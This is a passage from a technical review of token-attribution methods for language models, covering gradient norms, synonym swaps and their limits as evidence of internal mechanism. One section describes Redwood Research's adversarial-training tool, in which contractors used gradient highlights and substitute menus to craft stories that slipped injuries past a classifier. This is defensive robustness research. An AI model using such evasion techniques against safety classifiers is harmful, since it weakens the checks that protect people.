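They warned against generalizing from one model configuration to another, and every later benchmark has supported this warning. The best method changes between BERT and an LSTM, between LLaMA and Qwen, and between a fine-tuned Gemma and an instruction-following one. Their results for particular methods have replicated less well. Integrated gradients usually beat plain gradients in their plausibility tests, but did poorly on BERT and lost to the plain norm in about half of the settings Liu and colleagues tried.

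### What a passed test establishes

If a ranking passes a deletion test, the output depends on the top-ranked tokens, at least for that model, that kind of text and that way of removing tokens. The gradient norm passes for many models, usually by a wide margin over chance when the removed tokens are replaced with vectors of zeros. It is therefore a reasonable way to choose which parts of a prompt to examine first.

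A ranking can pass these tests without containing any information about the model's internals. A researcher could blank every possible set of tokens of a given size, find the set that lowers the probability most, and rank those tokens first. No gradient method could beat this ranking at that number of tokens, and the researcher could produce it without looking at a weight or an attention head. Shilpika and colleagues come close to this in practice. They designed their score to ignore how the model computes its probabilities, and it is competitive with methods that use gradients.

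Tests with planted shortcuts have the same limit, even though the researchers know the rule. For the ordered pair, a perfect result highlights "zeroa" and "onea". The same highlight would be perfect if the label depended on the last of the two words instead of the first, or on the distance between them. Bastings and colleagues say that such scores do not reveal the model's logic or the interactions between its inputs. All these tests grade a list of tokens and don't check claims about which layers or heads use those tokens, or in what order.

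## What the highlighted tokens reveal in practice

Outside benchmarks, people who use gradient norms usually have to draw conclusions from a single prompt and its attribution map. In the published examples, the map is often a good guide to which part of the text to check, but people tend to conclude more from it than that.

### Political labels, instructions and a murder

Liu and colleagues give an example in which LLaMA-3.2 1B predicts a person's politics. The gradient norm of the "liberal" logit is highest at the token "Columbia", and that of the "conservative" logit is highest at "the South". They present this as a sign of possible political bias.

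The maps show that the model's score for each label reacts strongly to "Columbia", a name that isn't itself political. But the norm has no sign, so "Columbia" could lower the logit for "liberal". Each map explains a separate logit, so the name could also raise both labels equally. The maps also don't show whether "Columbia" matters as a university, as a city or as a word that often appears near "liberal" in the training data. An auditor could settle the first two points by editing the sentence and comparing the probabilities, but it is harder to find out why the name matters.

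The missing sign matters more in an example with instructions like those in a system prompt, where the logit for "truthful" depends most on "deceive" and the logit for "nice" on "argue". Liu and colleagues say this map shows how the model understands instructions, but a model that merely associates words with their opposites could produce the same map.

Liu and colleagues also wrote a murder mystery of about 50 tokens, in which a detective narrows the weapon down to a cleaver, a shovel or a screwdriver and then names the killer. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, the prediction of each suspect depends on the matching clue. They call this multi-step inference, but the model could be using a single association between a trade and its tools.

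### Translating Dante and continuing a series

Liu and colleagues had LLaMA-3.2 3B translate lines from Dante's *Inferno* and applied Fisher Scope, the variant that explains the whole set of next-token probabilities. When the model predicts "world", the influence falls mainly on the Italian "mondo". The phrase "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi" (roughly, a plea to remind other people of the speaker) has no word-for-word English equivalent. There, the model spreads its probability over several phrasings, and the influence spreads over several Italian words.

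Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has two translation strategies, one for words and one for phrases. The maps show which source words each prediction depends on, which could help someone check a doubtful translation, but they are weaker evidence of two strategies. A single procedure would produce both patterns if the next English word sometimes depended on one source word and sometimes on several together. The model may also have seen published translations of the poem in training, and the maps don't show whether it is recalling those or translating.

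The number series come closer to an experiment. Liu and colleagues turned each series into two-digit numbers separated by commas, asked LLaMA-3.2 to continue it, and used Temperature Scope to find the numbers that most affected the model's confidence. One series came from the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model whose values follow similar patterns again and again without repeating exactly. The highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the numbers just before the cutoff. The same happened with the logistic map, which computes each value from the last by

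$$x_{t+1} = 3.8\,x_t(1 - x_t)$$

Liu and colleagues take this as direct support for a recent conjecture that language models forecast by finding the best-matching earlier stretch and copying what came next. The maps fit that conjecture, but they would also fit a model that averages over all similar stretches. Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence, so a high score doesn't show that a number helped determine the forecast value. A more direct test would be to change the numbers that follow the matching stretch and see whether the forecast changes with them.

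Adding a steady drift to the Lorenz series moved the later values out of the range of the earlier ones, and the influence of the early part fell. This suggests that the model relies less on earlier stretches whose values are far from the current ones, even if their shape is similar.

Brownian motion, a random walk, has no recurring patterns. Later numbers had more influence overall, but the scores were irregular. In one series, a sudden drop around position 100 happened to resemble a drop near the cutoff at position 360. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model treated such coincidences as patterns. A person searching a long, jagged map for matching stretches can make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues show maps for only four random walks, too few to tell whether high scores fall on matching stretches more often than chance.

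### Debugging a prompt with Sequence Salience

A token-by-token map of a prompt several hundred tokens long is hard to read. Sequence Salience, a tool by Tenney and colleagues, lets a user divide the text into words, sentences, lines or paragraphs, or into units that match a custom search pattern. It adds up the token scores in each unit and adjusts the colour scale to the totals.

In one of their case studies, a hypothetical developer wants Gemma, Google's open-weight model, to recommend dishes from a menu. The prompt contains three worked examples, each with a diner's likes and dislikes, a dish, a short analysis and a recommendation. The developer tests it on a quiche Lorraine for a diner who likes cheese but can't eat eggs. The model correctly notes that the dish contains eggs, but adds that the diner "might not like it, but it's worth trying".

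The developer selects this recommendation and looks at the map by sentence. One of the darkest sentences is the analysis in the second example, about onion soup and a diner who dislikes onions. The analysis correctly notes that the soup contains onions, but the next line recommends the soup with "You have to try it", probably because of a copying error. The developer corrects that line and reruns the prompt.

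The highlighted sentence had nothing wrong with it, but it showed the developer roughly where to look, and the mistake was in the next line. The developer would also have found it by proofreading carefully, though in a longer prompt the map could save a lot of time. The highlight alone couldn't establish that the faulty example caused the bad advice, so the developer had to run the corrected prompt.

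The imagined developer then adds two principles to the prompt, one of which asks for clear advice about dietary restrictions. The model now answers that the quiche is "Not suitable for you", and the highlights fall about equally on that principle and on the model's own analysis. By then the prompt has changed twice, so the answer doesn't show how much each change contributed.

In another case, Gemma sets up a school mathematics problem with the right numbers but miscalculates. The highlights are spread evenly over the earlier answers in the prompt, and the developer suspects that the calculation annotations in the text are interfering. Removing the annotations concentrates the highlights on the relevant numbers, but the answer is still wrong. The developer learns that the model can depend on the right numbers and still miscalculate, but not where the arithmetic fails. Tenney and colleagues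 describe most such scores as useful heuristics that do not causally predict what a model will do.

Sequence Salience is still available in the *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, an open-source program from PAIR, a Google research group. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* recommends the program to developers and doesn't mention a successor. The project describes itself as under active development by a small team, but its latest version, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), came out in December 2024, almost two years ago. Ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* page counts about 6,600 downloads in a month, so the tool evidently still has users, though some of the downloads may be automatic.

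### Influence that passes through generated text

Current models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Attributing the answer directly to the prompt then misses much of the prompt's influence, because the model may draw on the reasoning it has already written.

Suppose a model reads two prompt sentences, P1 and P2, writes an intermediate result R and then writes the answer. An attribution method finds that R depends 90% on P1 and 10% on P2, and that the answer depends 80% on R, 20% on P2 and not at all on P1 directly. A map that shows only direct influence from the prompt attributes the answer entirely to P2. Including influence through R, P1's share is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and P2's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

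Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turned this calculation into a general method called CAGE. They run an ordinary attribution method for every generated token, with both the prompt and the earlier output as inputs. They set negative scores to zero and divide the rest so that each generated token's incoming scores add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table, the total influence along all paths is

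$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum is finite because tokens can only influence later tokens. In practice, Walker and Ewetz work with whole sentences to reduce the amount of computation.

CAGE was tested with five attribution methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. The gradient norm was not one of them, although its scores could go into the same table and would need no clipping. One test inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and measured coverage, the fraction of the original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. The table averages the results over the four models.

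| Attribution method | Direct influence only | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Context length probing | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| ReAGent | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Sentence replacement | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The last three methods alter the text and rerun the model. Coverage rose by an average of 40% across all 20 combinations of method and model, and the largest increase was 134%. Most of the gain came from ReAGent and sentence replacement. The average increase for integrated gradients was about 4%, so users of gradient norms have little reason to expect an increase near 40%.

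Coverage also rewards an explanation for matching how a good solver should use the problem. If the model ignored a necessary sentence and guessed, a faithful map would get a low score. The deletion tests are more relevant here, and CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the mathematics problems. (The paper's abstract gives 40% as the average gain in faithfulness, but that figure is the gain in coverage.)

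In another example, a prompt lists five facts, and the model repeats the second, third and fifth. Direct attribution traces the third and fifth to their originals in the prompt. CAGE also gives some credit to the second fact. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has already listed to avoid repeating it. That may be right, but the second fact would also get credit if the later lines of the output depended on the first for any other reason, such as its format. Walker and Ewetz say they don't intend the graph as a direct account of the model's internal computation.

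### High scores that come from position

Some highlights have little to do with what a token means. The first few tokens are often attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention whatever they are, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when it has nothing useful to retrieve. Changing one of these tokens can affect many heads at once, so its gradient norm can be large even if the word is irrelevant.

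Attention sinks distorted the maps much more when Liu and colleagues averaged gradients along the integrated-gradients path than when they used a single gradient. About 1% of the way from a blank input to the real one, nearly all the influence was on the first positions, and it fell off roughly exponentially after them. The gradients at that point on the path were also unusually large, so they dominated the average. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. In the averaged map of the political example, early tokens overshadowed "Columbia". The averaging also took about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient.

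A high gradient norm at a sink correctly shows that the output is sensitive to that embedding, but it is a mistake to assume that the sensitivity comes from the word's meaning. Putting a neutral sentence in front of the prompt is one way to check. If the high score stays at the first position instead of moving with the word, position is the likely explanation.

### Highlights that confirm expectations

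Liu and colleagues judge the averaged map to be worse because it hides "Columbia", which they call semantically decisive. The averaging problems they found are real, but they had no separate test showing that "Columbia" was decisive. They relied on the original gradient map and on the fact that a link between Columbia and liberal politics makes sense to people. Similarly, they prefer Temperature Scope for number series partly because its maps are easier to interpret than those of the other two variants. Choosing among several maps this way makes the chosen one more likely to look convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

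Readers can also come away from accurate scores with a distorted ranking of the words because of how the scores are displayed. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) studied how important people think a word was after seeing it highlighted. With an ordinary heat map, their judgements depended on the score, but also on the word's length and how common it is (both p < 0.0001). The word's position in the sentence made no detectable difference.

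Another test of highlights is whether they help people correct or predict a model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited texts to make a BERT classifier less confident. Some saw highlights from LIME, some saw highlights from integrated gradients, and some saw the word weights of a simple linear model that imitated BERT, along with 40 words that the linear model generally treated as strong cues. Edits to the top 20% of highlighted words reduced BERT's confidence more when participants saw integrated gradients or the linear model than when they saw LIME.

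This is evidence that the choice of highlight affects what people can do with it. But the advantage appeared in the training phase of the study, so it doesn't show that participants learned anything they could later apply to new texts. Participants' edits using the list of 40 cue words also lowered the classifier's confidence and changed its predictions. A general list may be more useful than a map of one text, because it describes what the classifier tends to do across many texts.

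*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) measured how much AI-written code remained after programmers had edited it with and without highlights. The highlights marked doubtful parts of a model's output, rather than influential parts of its input. Without highlights, 79.3% of the tokens survived. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given a low probability made almost no difference (79.8%). When the highlights came from a second model that predicted which tokens people would edit, 75.3% survived. Unlike gradient norms, the highlights that changed what people did were designed around their task.

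None of these studies tested gradient norms on a modern language model, and Yin and Neubig's study with GPT-2 left them out too. There is no good evidence yet on whether gradient-norm highlights help people predict or correct such a model.

### Scores that nobody reads

Some methods use token scores as an intermediate step, so people don't need to interpret them. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses them for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its intermediate vectors as it runs. It scores tokens by attributing to them the difference in log-probability between a preferred and an unwanted answer, such as a true and a false one.

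Nguyen and colleagues use integrated gradients to find the three prompt tokens that most favour the good answer and the three that most favour the bad one. They blank each group separately and record how the vector at the last position changes in every layer. Across 50 examples, they extract the main direction of change for each group, then subtract the bad-answer direction from the good-answer direction. They add the result to the model's vectors at every layer and position, and rescale each vector to its original length.

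The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text for each way the method chooses its tokens.

| Choice of tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
| Random | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
| Plain gradients | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
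| Integrated gradients | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |

More than a quarter of the total improvement appears even with random tokens, so part of the benefit comes from the rest of the procedure. Plain gradients add about 2.6 points to the random-token result, and integrated gradients add about 7. This lead is a little surprising, because integrated gradients did poorly in several faithfulness tests. Their sign probably helps, since the procedure needs to separate tokens that favour the good answer from tokens that favour the bad one, which a gradient norm could not do. The steered model scored almost the same as before on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (69.15% against 69.27%). The procedure made the model more truthful, but the attribution scores don't explain why the original model preferred false answers, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the correction isn't guaranteed to work.

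*ABLE* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) uses gradient × input to compare 239 open-weight models. It gives every model the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions and scores each question token by its contribution to the log-probability of each option. Models split text into tokens differently, so the method spreads each token's score evenly over its characters, then adds up the character scores in each word. A random projection compresses the resulting list of on the order of 100,000 scores into a short vector that serves as the model's fingerprint.

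Fine-tuned models often had fingerprints close to those of the models they came from. A classifier that used the fingerprints to decide whether two models had a documented relationship was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the best alternative. This lead is weak evidence that the fingerprints work better, because the dataset has only 135 pairs and each test used about 27 of them. Using the fingerprints to choose which model should answer a given question gave 67.6% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for a system trained specifically for the task and 60.5% for always using the single best model. Benchmark scores predicted from the fingerprints had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 with the reported scores.

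Wang and colleagues warn that similar fingerprints do not prove that one model derives from another, because similar training data or objectives could also produce them. The method's success also does not show that its scores mark the right words. A fingerprint only has to be stable for one model and different between unrelated ones, and a consistently wrong attribution could meet both conditions.

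## Replacing important tokens with synonyms

Someone who sees a highlighted word in an attribution map may want to replace it and see how the model's output changes. To do this routinely with gradient norms, an investigator can rank the tokens by score, list substitutes for the top few, rerun the model on each altered text and study the substitutes that change the output most. The investigator can then keep one of the changes, recompute the scores and repeat the process.

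Rerunning the model with a synonym measures the effect of a real edit, so it avoids the errors of the first-order swap estimate. Suppose a classifier rates "a slow but rewarding film" 80% positive, and "slow" has the highest gradient norm. Reruns might give 79% for "unhurried", 86% for "leisurely" and 62% for "sluggish". The rating clearly depends on which near-synonym is used, but the reason is much less clear, because the words also differ in tone, frequency and tokenization.

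### Redwood Research's rewriting tool

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a version of this routine into an interface for testing a text classifier. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier, which takes three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and predicts whether anyone is injured in the fourth. The researchers wanted it to miss almost no injuries, so they paid contractors to find injuries it missed and added those passages to its training data.

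The contractors started from a passage that described an injury and edited it until the classifier's score fell below 5%, while trying to keep the injury clear to a reader. The interface highlighted in yellow the tokens with the largest gradient magnitudes. Clicking on any token opened a menu of substitutes, sorted by how much each one lowered the score. A second language model, DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, proposed plausible substitutes for that position.

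These substitutes were not always synonyms. For "sword" in one passage, they included "katana", "machete" and "hammer". A fill-in model generates words that fit the sentence, and "hammer" fits in many of the sentences where "sword" does.

The first evidence that the substitution menu helped came from one contractor. With the menu, about every 20 minutes the contractor found an injury that the classifier missed. Without it, the contractor found only one in 3.5 hours. Ziegler and colleagues reported this as a factor of 10 but called the experiment informal, and a single success is weak evidence for a rate. If successes come at random, one in 3.5 hours is compatible with a true average of one every 40 minutes or so, or with a much longer interval.

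A later comparison with more contractors found a smaller benefit. The tools cut the average time per success from 20 minutes to 13 against the original classifier, and from 44 minutes to 26 against the version retrained on all the contractors' earlier finds. The contractors were therefore about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast with the tools. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), describes them as "twice as fast". He guesses that the gain would be much larger for more blatant failures, but gives no measurement.

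Neither experiment tested the highlighting separately. The first concerned the substitution menu, and the second compared having the tools with not having them. Ziegler writes that the team did not analyse individual tools, such as the highlighting. The menu could easily account for most of the benefit, because it showed the measured effect of each substitute and worked on every token, highlighted or not.

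### What a swap can establish

If a model always gives the same output for the same text, a single synonym swap that changes the output proves that the output depends on the wording at that position, at least in that sentence. This test doesn't require knowing how the model works.

A swap is most informative when the correct answer stays the same. A stab wound is an injury whether the weapon is a sword or a katana, so a classifier that changed its answer would be relying on something besides the injury. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a similar example with two requests for legal advice. The model's answers depend mainly on the alleged crime in one request, but on the person's name, which is irrelevant, in the other. An auditor who found this could try other names to see whether the model treats some of them differently.

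A few swaps can sometimes identify a surface cue that the model relies on. For example, changing the numerical rating in a film review might reverse the model's verdict, while changing the enthusiastic words does nothing. A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret, because another word may supply the same information.

### Synonyms differ in more than meaning

People often change the meaning of a text even when they are trying to preserve it. Early in Redwood's data collection, labellers found a clear injury in only about 40% of the passages that contractors rewrote and were unsure about another 30%. The share with a clear injury rose to 70% after the contractors received feedback. When a rewrite changes the meaning, a different output may be correct.

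Rewrites that preserve the meaning can still differ in how common their words are. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite school mathematics problems in more common and in rarer words. They kept 738 pairs that three annotators all judged to have the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.54% of the problems in the more common wording and 63.55% in the rarer wording. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B also scored about eight points higher with the more common wording. The instructions asked for "more complex" words in one version and "simpler" words in the other, so the experiment doesn't isolate frequency. But someone who replaced a common word with a rare synonym could easily mistake this kind of effect for a response to the word's meaning.

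Rarer words are also more likely to consist of several tokens, and the split alone can affect the model's output. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) changes how text is split into tokens without changing its letters. In "The river had carved a deep canyon over", splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" lowers the log-probability that OLMo-2 7B gives to the target text by 4.02, making it about 56 times less likely. This was the largest effect among 526 possible splits in twenty sentences, so a typical split has a smaller effect.

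Other evidence on tokenization is mixed. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) finds that models give a string significantly more probability when it is a single token than when it is split, though mostly in small models trained on English. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better when every word in the input is a single token. Split words, such as "Ostriches" ("O", "str", "ich", "es"), are probably also rarer, so that comparison may partly reflect word frequency. By contrast, *Broken Tokens?* (2025) finds that instruction-tuned models are surprisingly robust to splits they never saw in training, and that some unusual splits improve results in arithmetic and code. These findings are compatible, because a model can give the same answer even if the answer's probability has changed a lot.

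A synonym can also be more or less specific than the original word. *Prompt Engineering* (2025) replaced words in prompts with more specific synonyms, and performance generally got worse as the share of replaced words increased. Replacing nouns did more harm than replacing verbs. Synonyms can also differ in tone. "Kid" and "child" can refer to the same person, but a classifier may have learned to associate "kid" with casual writing.

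### Controlled minimal pairs

The best way to deal with these side effects is to make them cancel. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ only in the property under test, such as "Victoria finds this book" and the ungrammatical "Victoria finds these book". The measurement is the difference

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{acceptable sentence}) - \log p(\text{unacceptable sentence})$$

If a rare noun lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount, $\Delta$ doesn't change.

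White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, generated 1,000 such pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns, at three levels of word frequency. At the rarest level, the nouns, verbs and adjectives each occur roughly once in 6 to 60 million words. In all seven base models, sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer. But the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability almost as often, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the most common level to the rarest. Someone who looked only at the probability of single sentences might have concluded that rare words disrupt the models' grammar.

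Using many pairs also shows how far a result extends beyond one sentence. The largest losses came in patterns that require knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive ("lauded by most laymen" is acceptable, "toiled by most laymen" isn't). Patterns that depend on visible endings and agreement, such as "this" with a singular noun, showed little loss or improved slightly. Two investigators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about rare words if one tested a single sentence with a passive verb and the other tested a single sentence with "this".

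What the pairs have in common also matters. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) uses swaps to test syntax and meaning, and finds that models perform much worse on rare words than on frequent ones. White and Arase explain that it is meant to measure how well a model has learned rare words from known training data, whereas White and Arase hold a grammatical contrast fixed and vary the words around it.

Findings from single texts sometimes apply to other texts. Ziegler writes that many of Redwood's contractors found simple tactics they could reuse. However, passages they wrote against one version of the classifier worked less well against versions with more of this training. Ziegler suspects that the later versions had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style, without becoming much more reliable on other text.

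### Low-ranked tokens and combinations

Ranking tokens by gradient first limits the search to tokens with large gradients. If a film review contains two ratings and either is enough for a positive verdict, both gradients can be zero, so the investigator would never try replacing either rating. On a short text, the investigator can avoid this problem by testing every token. Testing five substitutes for each of 50 tokens takes 250 runs.

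On a longer text, the investigator can replace a random sample of low-ranked tokens with synonyms for comparison. Without this comparison, a change in output after replacing the highlighted words would seem to confirm that they were important, even though replacing other words might have changed the output just as much.

Replacing tokens one at a time still misses effects that appear only when two are replaced together. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) describes a classifier that is 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" is negative, and 99.84% confident about "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Since the three extra adjectives barely change the confidence, replacing one of the four with a neutral word would probably have little effect.

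Negation causes a different problem. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) analyses a review in which most words individually count against a positive verdict, but a strong interaction between "not" and "bad" makes the verdict positive. Suppose an investigator replaces "bad" with "poor" in "not a bad film", and the classifier's score falls from 1.5 to −0.5. The investigator may conclude that the classifier considers "poor" a much harsher word. Invented scores for the same swap without "not" suggest another explanation:

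| | "bad" | "poor" | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | −2.0 | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| With "not" | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The two adjectives are almost equally negative by themselves, so the score fell mainly because "not bad" is a common way of giving praise and "not poor" isn't. The difference between the two effects, −2.0 − (−0.1) = −1.9, measures this interaction. Calculating it requires the scores of all four versions.

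Deleting words has the same weakness. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) compares positive negated phrases, such as "isn't a bad film", with negative ones, such as "isn't very interesting", in an LSTM. Leaving out one part at a time detected some of the interactions between the negation and the words it negates, but the scores for the two kinds of phrase overlapped around zero, so it missed many others. A method that decomposes the network's internal calculation separated the two kinds clearly.

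The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten tokens with five substitutes each allow 50 single swaps, 1,125 double swaps and about 60 million versions of the text in all. *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021) therefore searches selectively, favouring substitutions with high Shapley values, which average a substitution's contribution over many combinations, and limiting how much of the text can change.

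Replacing important tokens with synonyms is a form of counterfactual editing, which looks for a text close to the original that produces a different output. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures how often such edits change the prediction and how much of the original they preserve. Tracking both makes the search more disciplined than trying synonyms until one gives an interesting result. The paper cautions that its edits are not necessarily the smallest possible.

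It also measures whether the edits fall on words that people had marked as evidence for the correct answer. This third measure is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because if a classifier relied on an irrelevant word, the edit that revealed this would score badly.

### Replacing tokens at random

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, developed an attribution method that uses replacements from the start and needs no gradients. Each step picks a random 30% of the tokens and replaces them with suggestions from RoBERTa. It then measures $\Delta p$, the fall in the probability of the token that the model originally predicted. Every replaced token's score rises by

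$$\ln\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$$

and every other token's score falls by the same amount. If the probability drops by 0.4, the replaced tokens gain about 0.85 and the others lose 0.85. (A softmax then rescales the scores.) The process ends when RoBERTa can replace the lowest-scoring 70% of the tokens and the original prediction is still among the model's top three.

Because the method replaces several tokens at once, it can detect redundancy. It will sometimes replace both ratings in the film review together, and if the verdict changes, both ratings' scores will rise. In one of Zhao and Shan's examples, GPT-2 is given a passage about arriving in Tennessee and staying in a favourite city, and predicts "Nashville". ReAGent gives high scores to "Tennessee" and "city". Integrated gradients also pick out "Tennessee", but assign some importance to an irrelevant sentence about a phone call.

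Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons. But they used the Soft-NS and Soft-NC measures, and Huang and Chan found a flaw in Soft-NS, so the lead may be smaller than it looks.

The results also depend on where the substitutes come from. Zhao and Shan tried random words from the vocabulary and describe the results as poor. The process took much longer, averaging more than 3,000 steps for every model, compared with fewer than 400 with RoBERTa. But on Soft-NC, random words scored higher than RoBERTa's suggestions for all six models (8.17 against 5.11 for the larger GPT-2 model, for example). This shows that automating the choice of substitutes doesn't make the choice neutral, though given the doubts about these measures, it isn't good evidence for using random words.

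### Choosing the substitutes and supplying the story

An investigator who chooses substitutes by hand has even more freedom, and usually has to explain the results too. Suppose "katana" lowers an injury score more than "hammer" does. The classifier may associate katanas with fantasy stories or collector's items, or it may give lower scores to sentences with rare words. All three explanations fit the result, and the investigator will tend to choose the one that sounds best. It is better to use each explanation to predict the scores of new sentences before running them. If rarity is the reason, rare words for harmless objects should lower the score as well.

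In 2023, critics of interpretability research warned about over-interpretation in general, arguing that studying a model for hours can give people a false sense of understanding and that it is very hard to tell which findings are solid. They also found Redwood's technique underwhelming because it only coloured the tokens with large gradients and then replaced them with synonyms.

This description of the tool is roughly accurate, though the substitutes weren't always synonyms. The criticism is less damaging to Redwood's use of the tool, because the contractors were looking for mistakes, and a labeller can confirm that a classifier missed an injury without knowing why. Some researchers also defend the highlighting as an early way to identify what a decision depends on, which better methods could improve. The warning applies much more strongly to anyone who uses the same steps to explain a model.

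Investigators can reduce their own influence by not choosing particular substitutes. Shilpika and colleagues do this by averaging over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Rauba and colleagues instead replace each token with its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), also accounts for the possibility that an answer changes after a swap by chance, since a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time.

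DBSA collects many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one. It turns each answer into a vector, so that two phrasings of the same advice count as similar, and compares the two sets using the energy distance:

$$E = 2A - B - C$$

$A$ is the average distance between an original answer and an altered one, and $B$ and $C$ are the average distances within each set. If $A$ is 0.30 and $B$ and $C$ are both 0.25, $E$ is 0.10. If all three are 0.25, $E$ is zero, because the swap made no more difference than running the prompt again. DBSA doesn't require access to the model's weights. It also gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the swap had no effect.

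Rauba and colleagues applied DBSA to a prompt asking for clinical advice, and none of the five words with the largest effects was statistically significant. They take this to confirm that the model is stable, but the test may have had too few samples to detect a real effect. They also average the p-values over a token's neighbours, which can hide an important swap. If one neighbour has a p-value of 0.001 and three others have 0.6, the average is about 0.45.

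The word rankings differed greatly between models. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest among seven models was 0.44. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to different words, which is another reason not to generalize from one model to the next. But noise would also lower the correlations, and running DBSA twice on the same model would show by how much. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that reliable neighbours are hard to find and that some are much further away than others. A nearest neighbour may also be an antonym, so the method doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

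### What swaps leave unseen

Even the most careful of these tests only compares texts with outputs, without examining the model's internals. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) gives an example of what such tests can miss. It examined one internal feature related to negation in each of three models. The feature in Gemma-3-4B responds mainly to the negation word itself, such as "not", the one in Llama-3.1-8B mainly to the negated predicate, and the one in Qwen3.5-9B to both.

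These are single features, and each model may also represent negation in other ways. But replacing "not" with "very" could change all three models' answers in the same way, and the answers alone wouldn't show that the features differ. The difference matters to someone who wants to know how a model processes negation, though a developer who only wants to know whether the model detects negation can ignore it.

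Swaps can still help with that second question when researchers also examine the model's internals. For example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" to find the features for California.

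## Why token scores do not identify the mechanism

Gradient norms and token swaps cannot identify the internal steps a model takes from prompt to output, and more careful versions of either would not help. Both depend only on the map from embeddings to target, meaning the target value for each possible set of embeddings. Two models can compute the same map through different internal steps, and every gradient norm and swap result would then be the same for both.

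The first premise follows from the definitions. A swap result is the difference between the target's values at two inputs, and a derivative is the limit of such a difference, divided by the distance between the inputs, as that distance shrinks to zero. Someone with an infinitely long table of inputs and target values could calculate both without seeing the network.

The second premise is familiar outside AI. A child can find 4 × 6 by adding four sixes or by recalling it from a multiplication table, and a teacher who sees only the answer can't tell which. Philosophers call the idea that different processes can produce the same result multiple realizability. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) applies it to studies that use AI models as stand-ins for people, and warns that a model can match people's behaviour while relying on different representations, algorithms or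 search strategies.

### A proof with linear models

Let one model compute its output directly from an embedding $e$, and let another go through an intermediate vector $h = Ae$:

$$y = We \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = Bh = B(Ae), \quad\text{with } W = BA$$

Suppose one model computes $We$ and a second computes $B(Ae)$, where $W = BA$. Their outputs are equal for every $e$, because $B(Ae) = (BA)e$. By the chain rule, the second model's derivative is $BA = W$, the same as the first's. Replacing $e$ with $e'$ also changes both outputs by $W(e' - e)$, so neither gradients nor swaps can distinguish the two models.

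For example, suppose one model computes $y = 3e_1 + 4e_2$ directly. A two-step model could compute the same output from $h = (e_1 + e_2,\ e_2)$ and $y = 3h_1 + h_2$. Another could use $h = (e_1,\ 2e_2)$ and $y = 3h_1 + 2h_2$. The table compares all three models when the current token is at $(1, 1)$ and the replacement is at $(0, 2)$.

| Test | Direct model | $h = (e_1 + e_2,\ e_2)$ | $h = (e_1,\ 2e_2)$ |
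|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the current token | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gradient and its norm | (3, 4), 5 | (3, 4), 5 | (3, 4), 5 |
| Output after swapping the token | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Output after replacing only $h_1$ | no $h$ to change | 7 | 4 |
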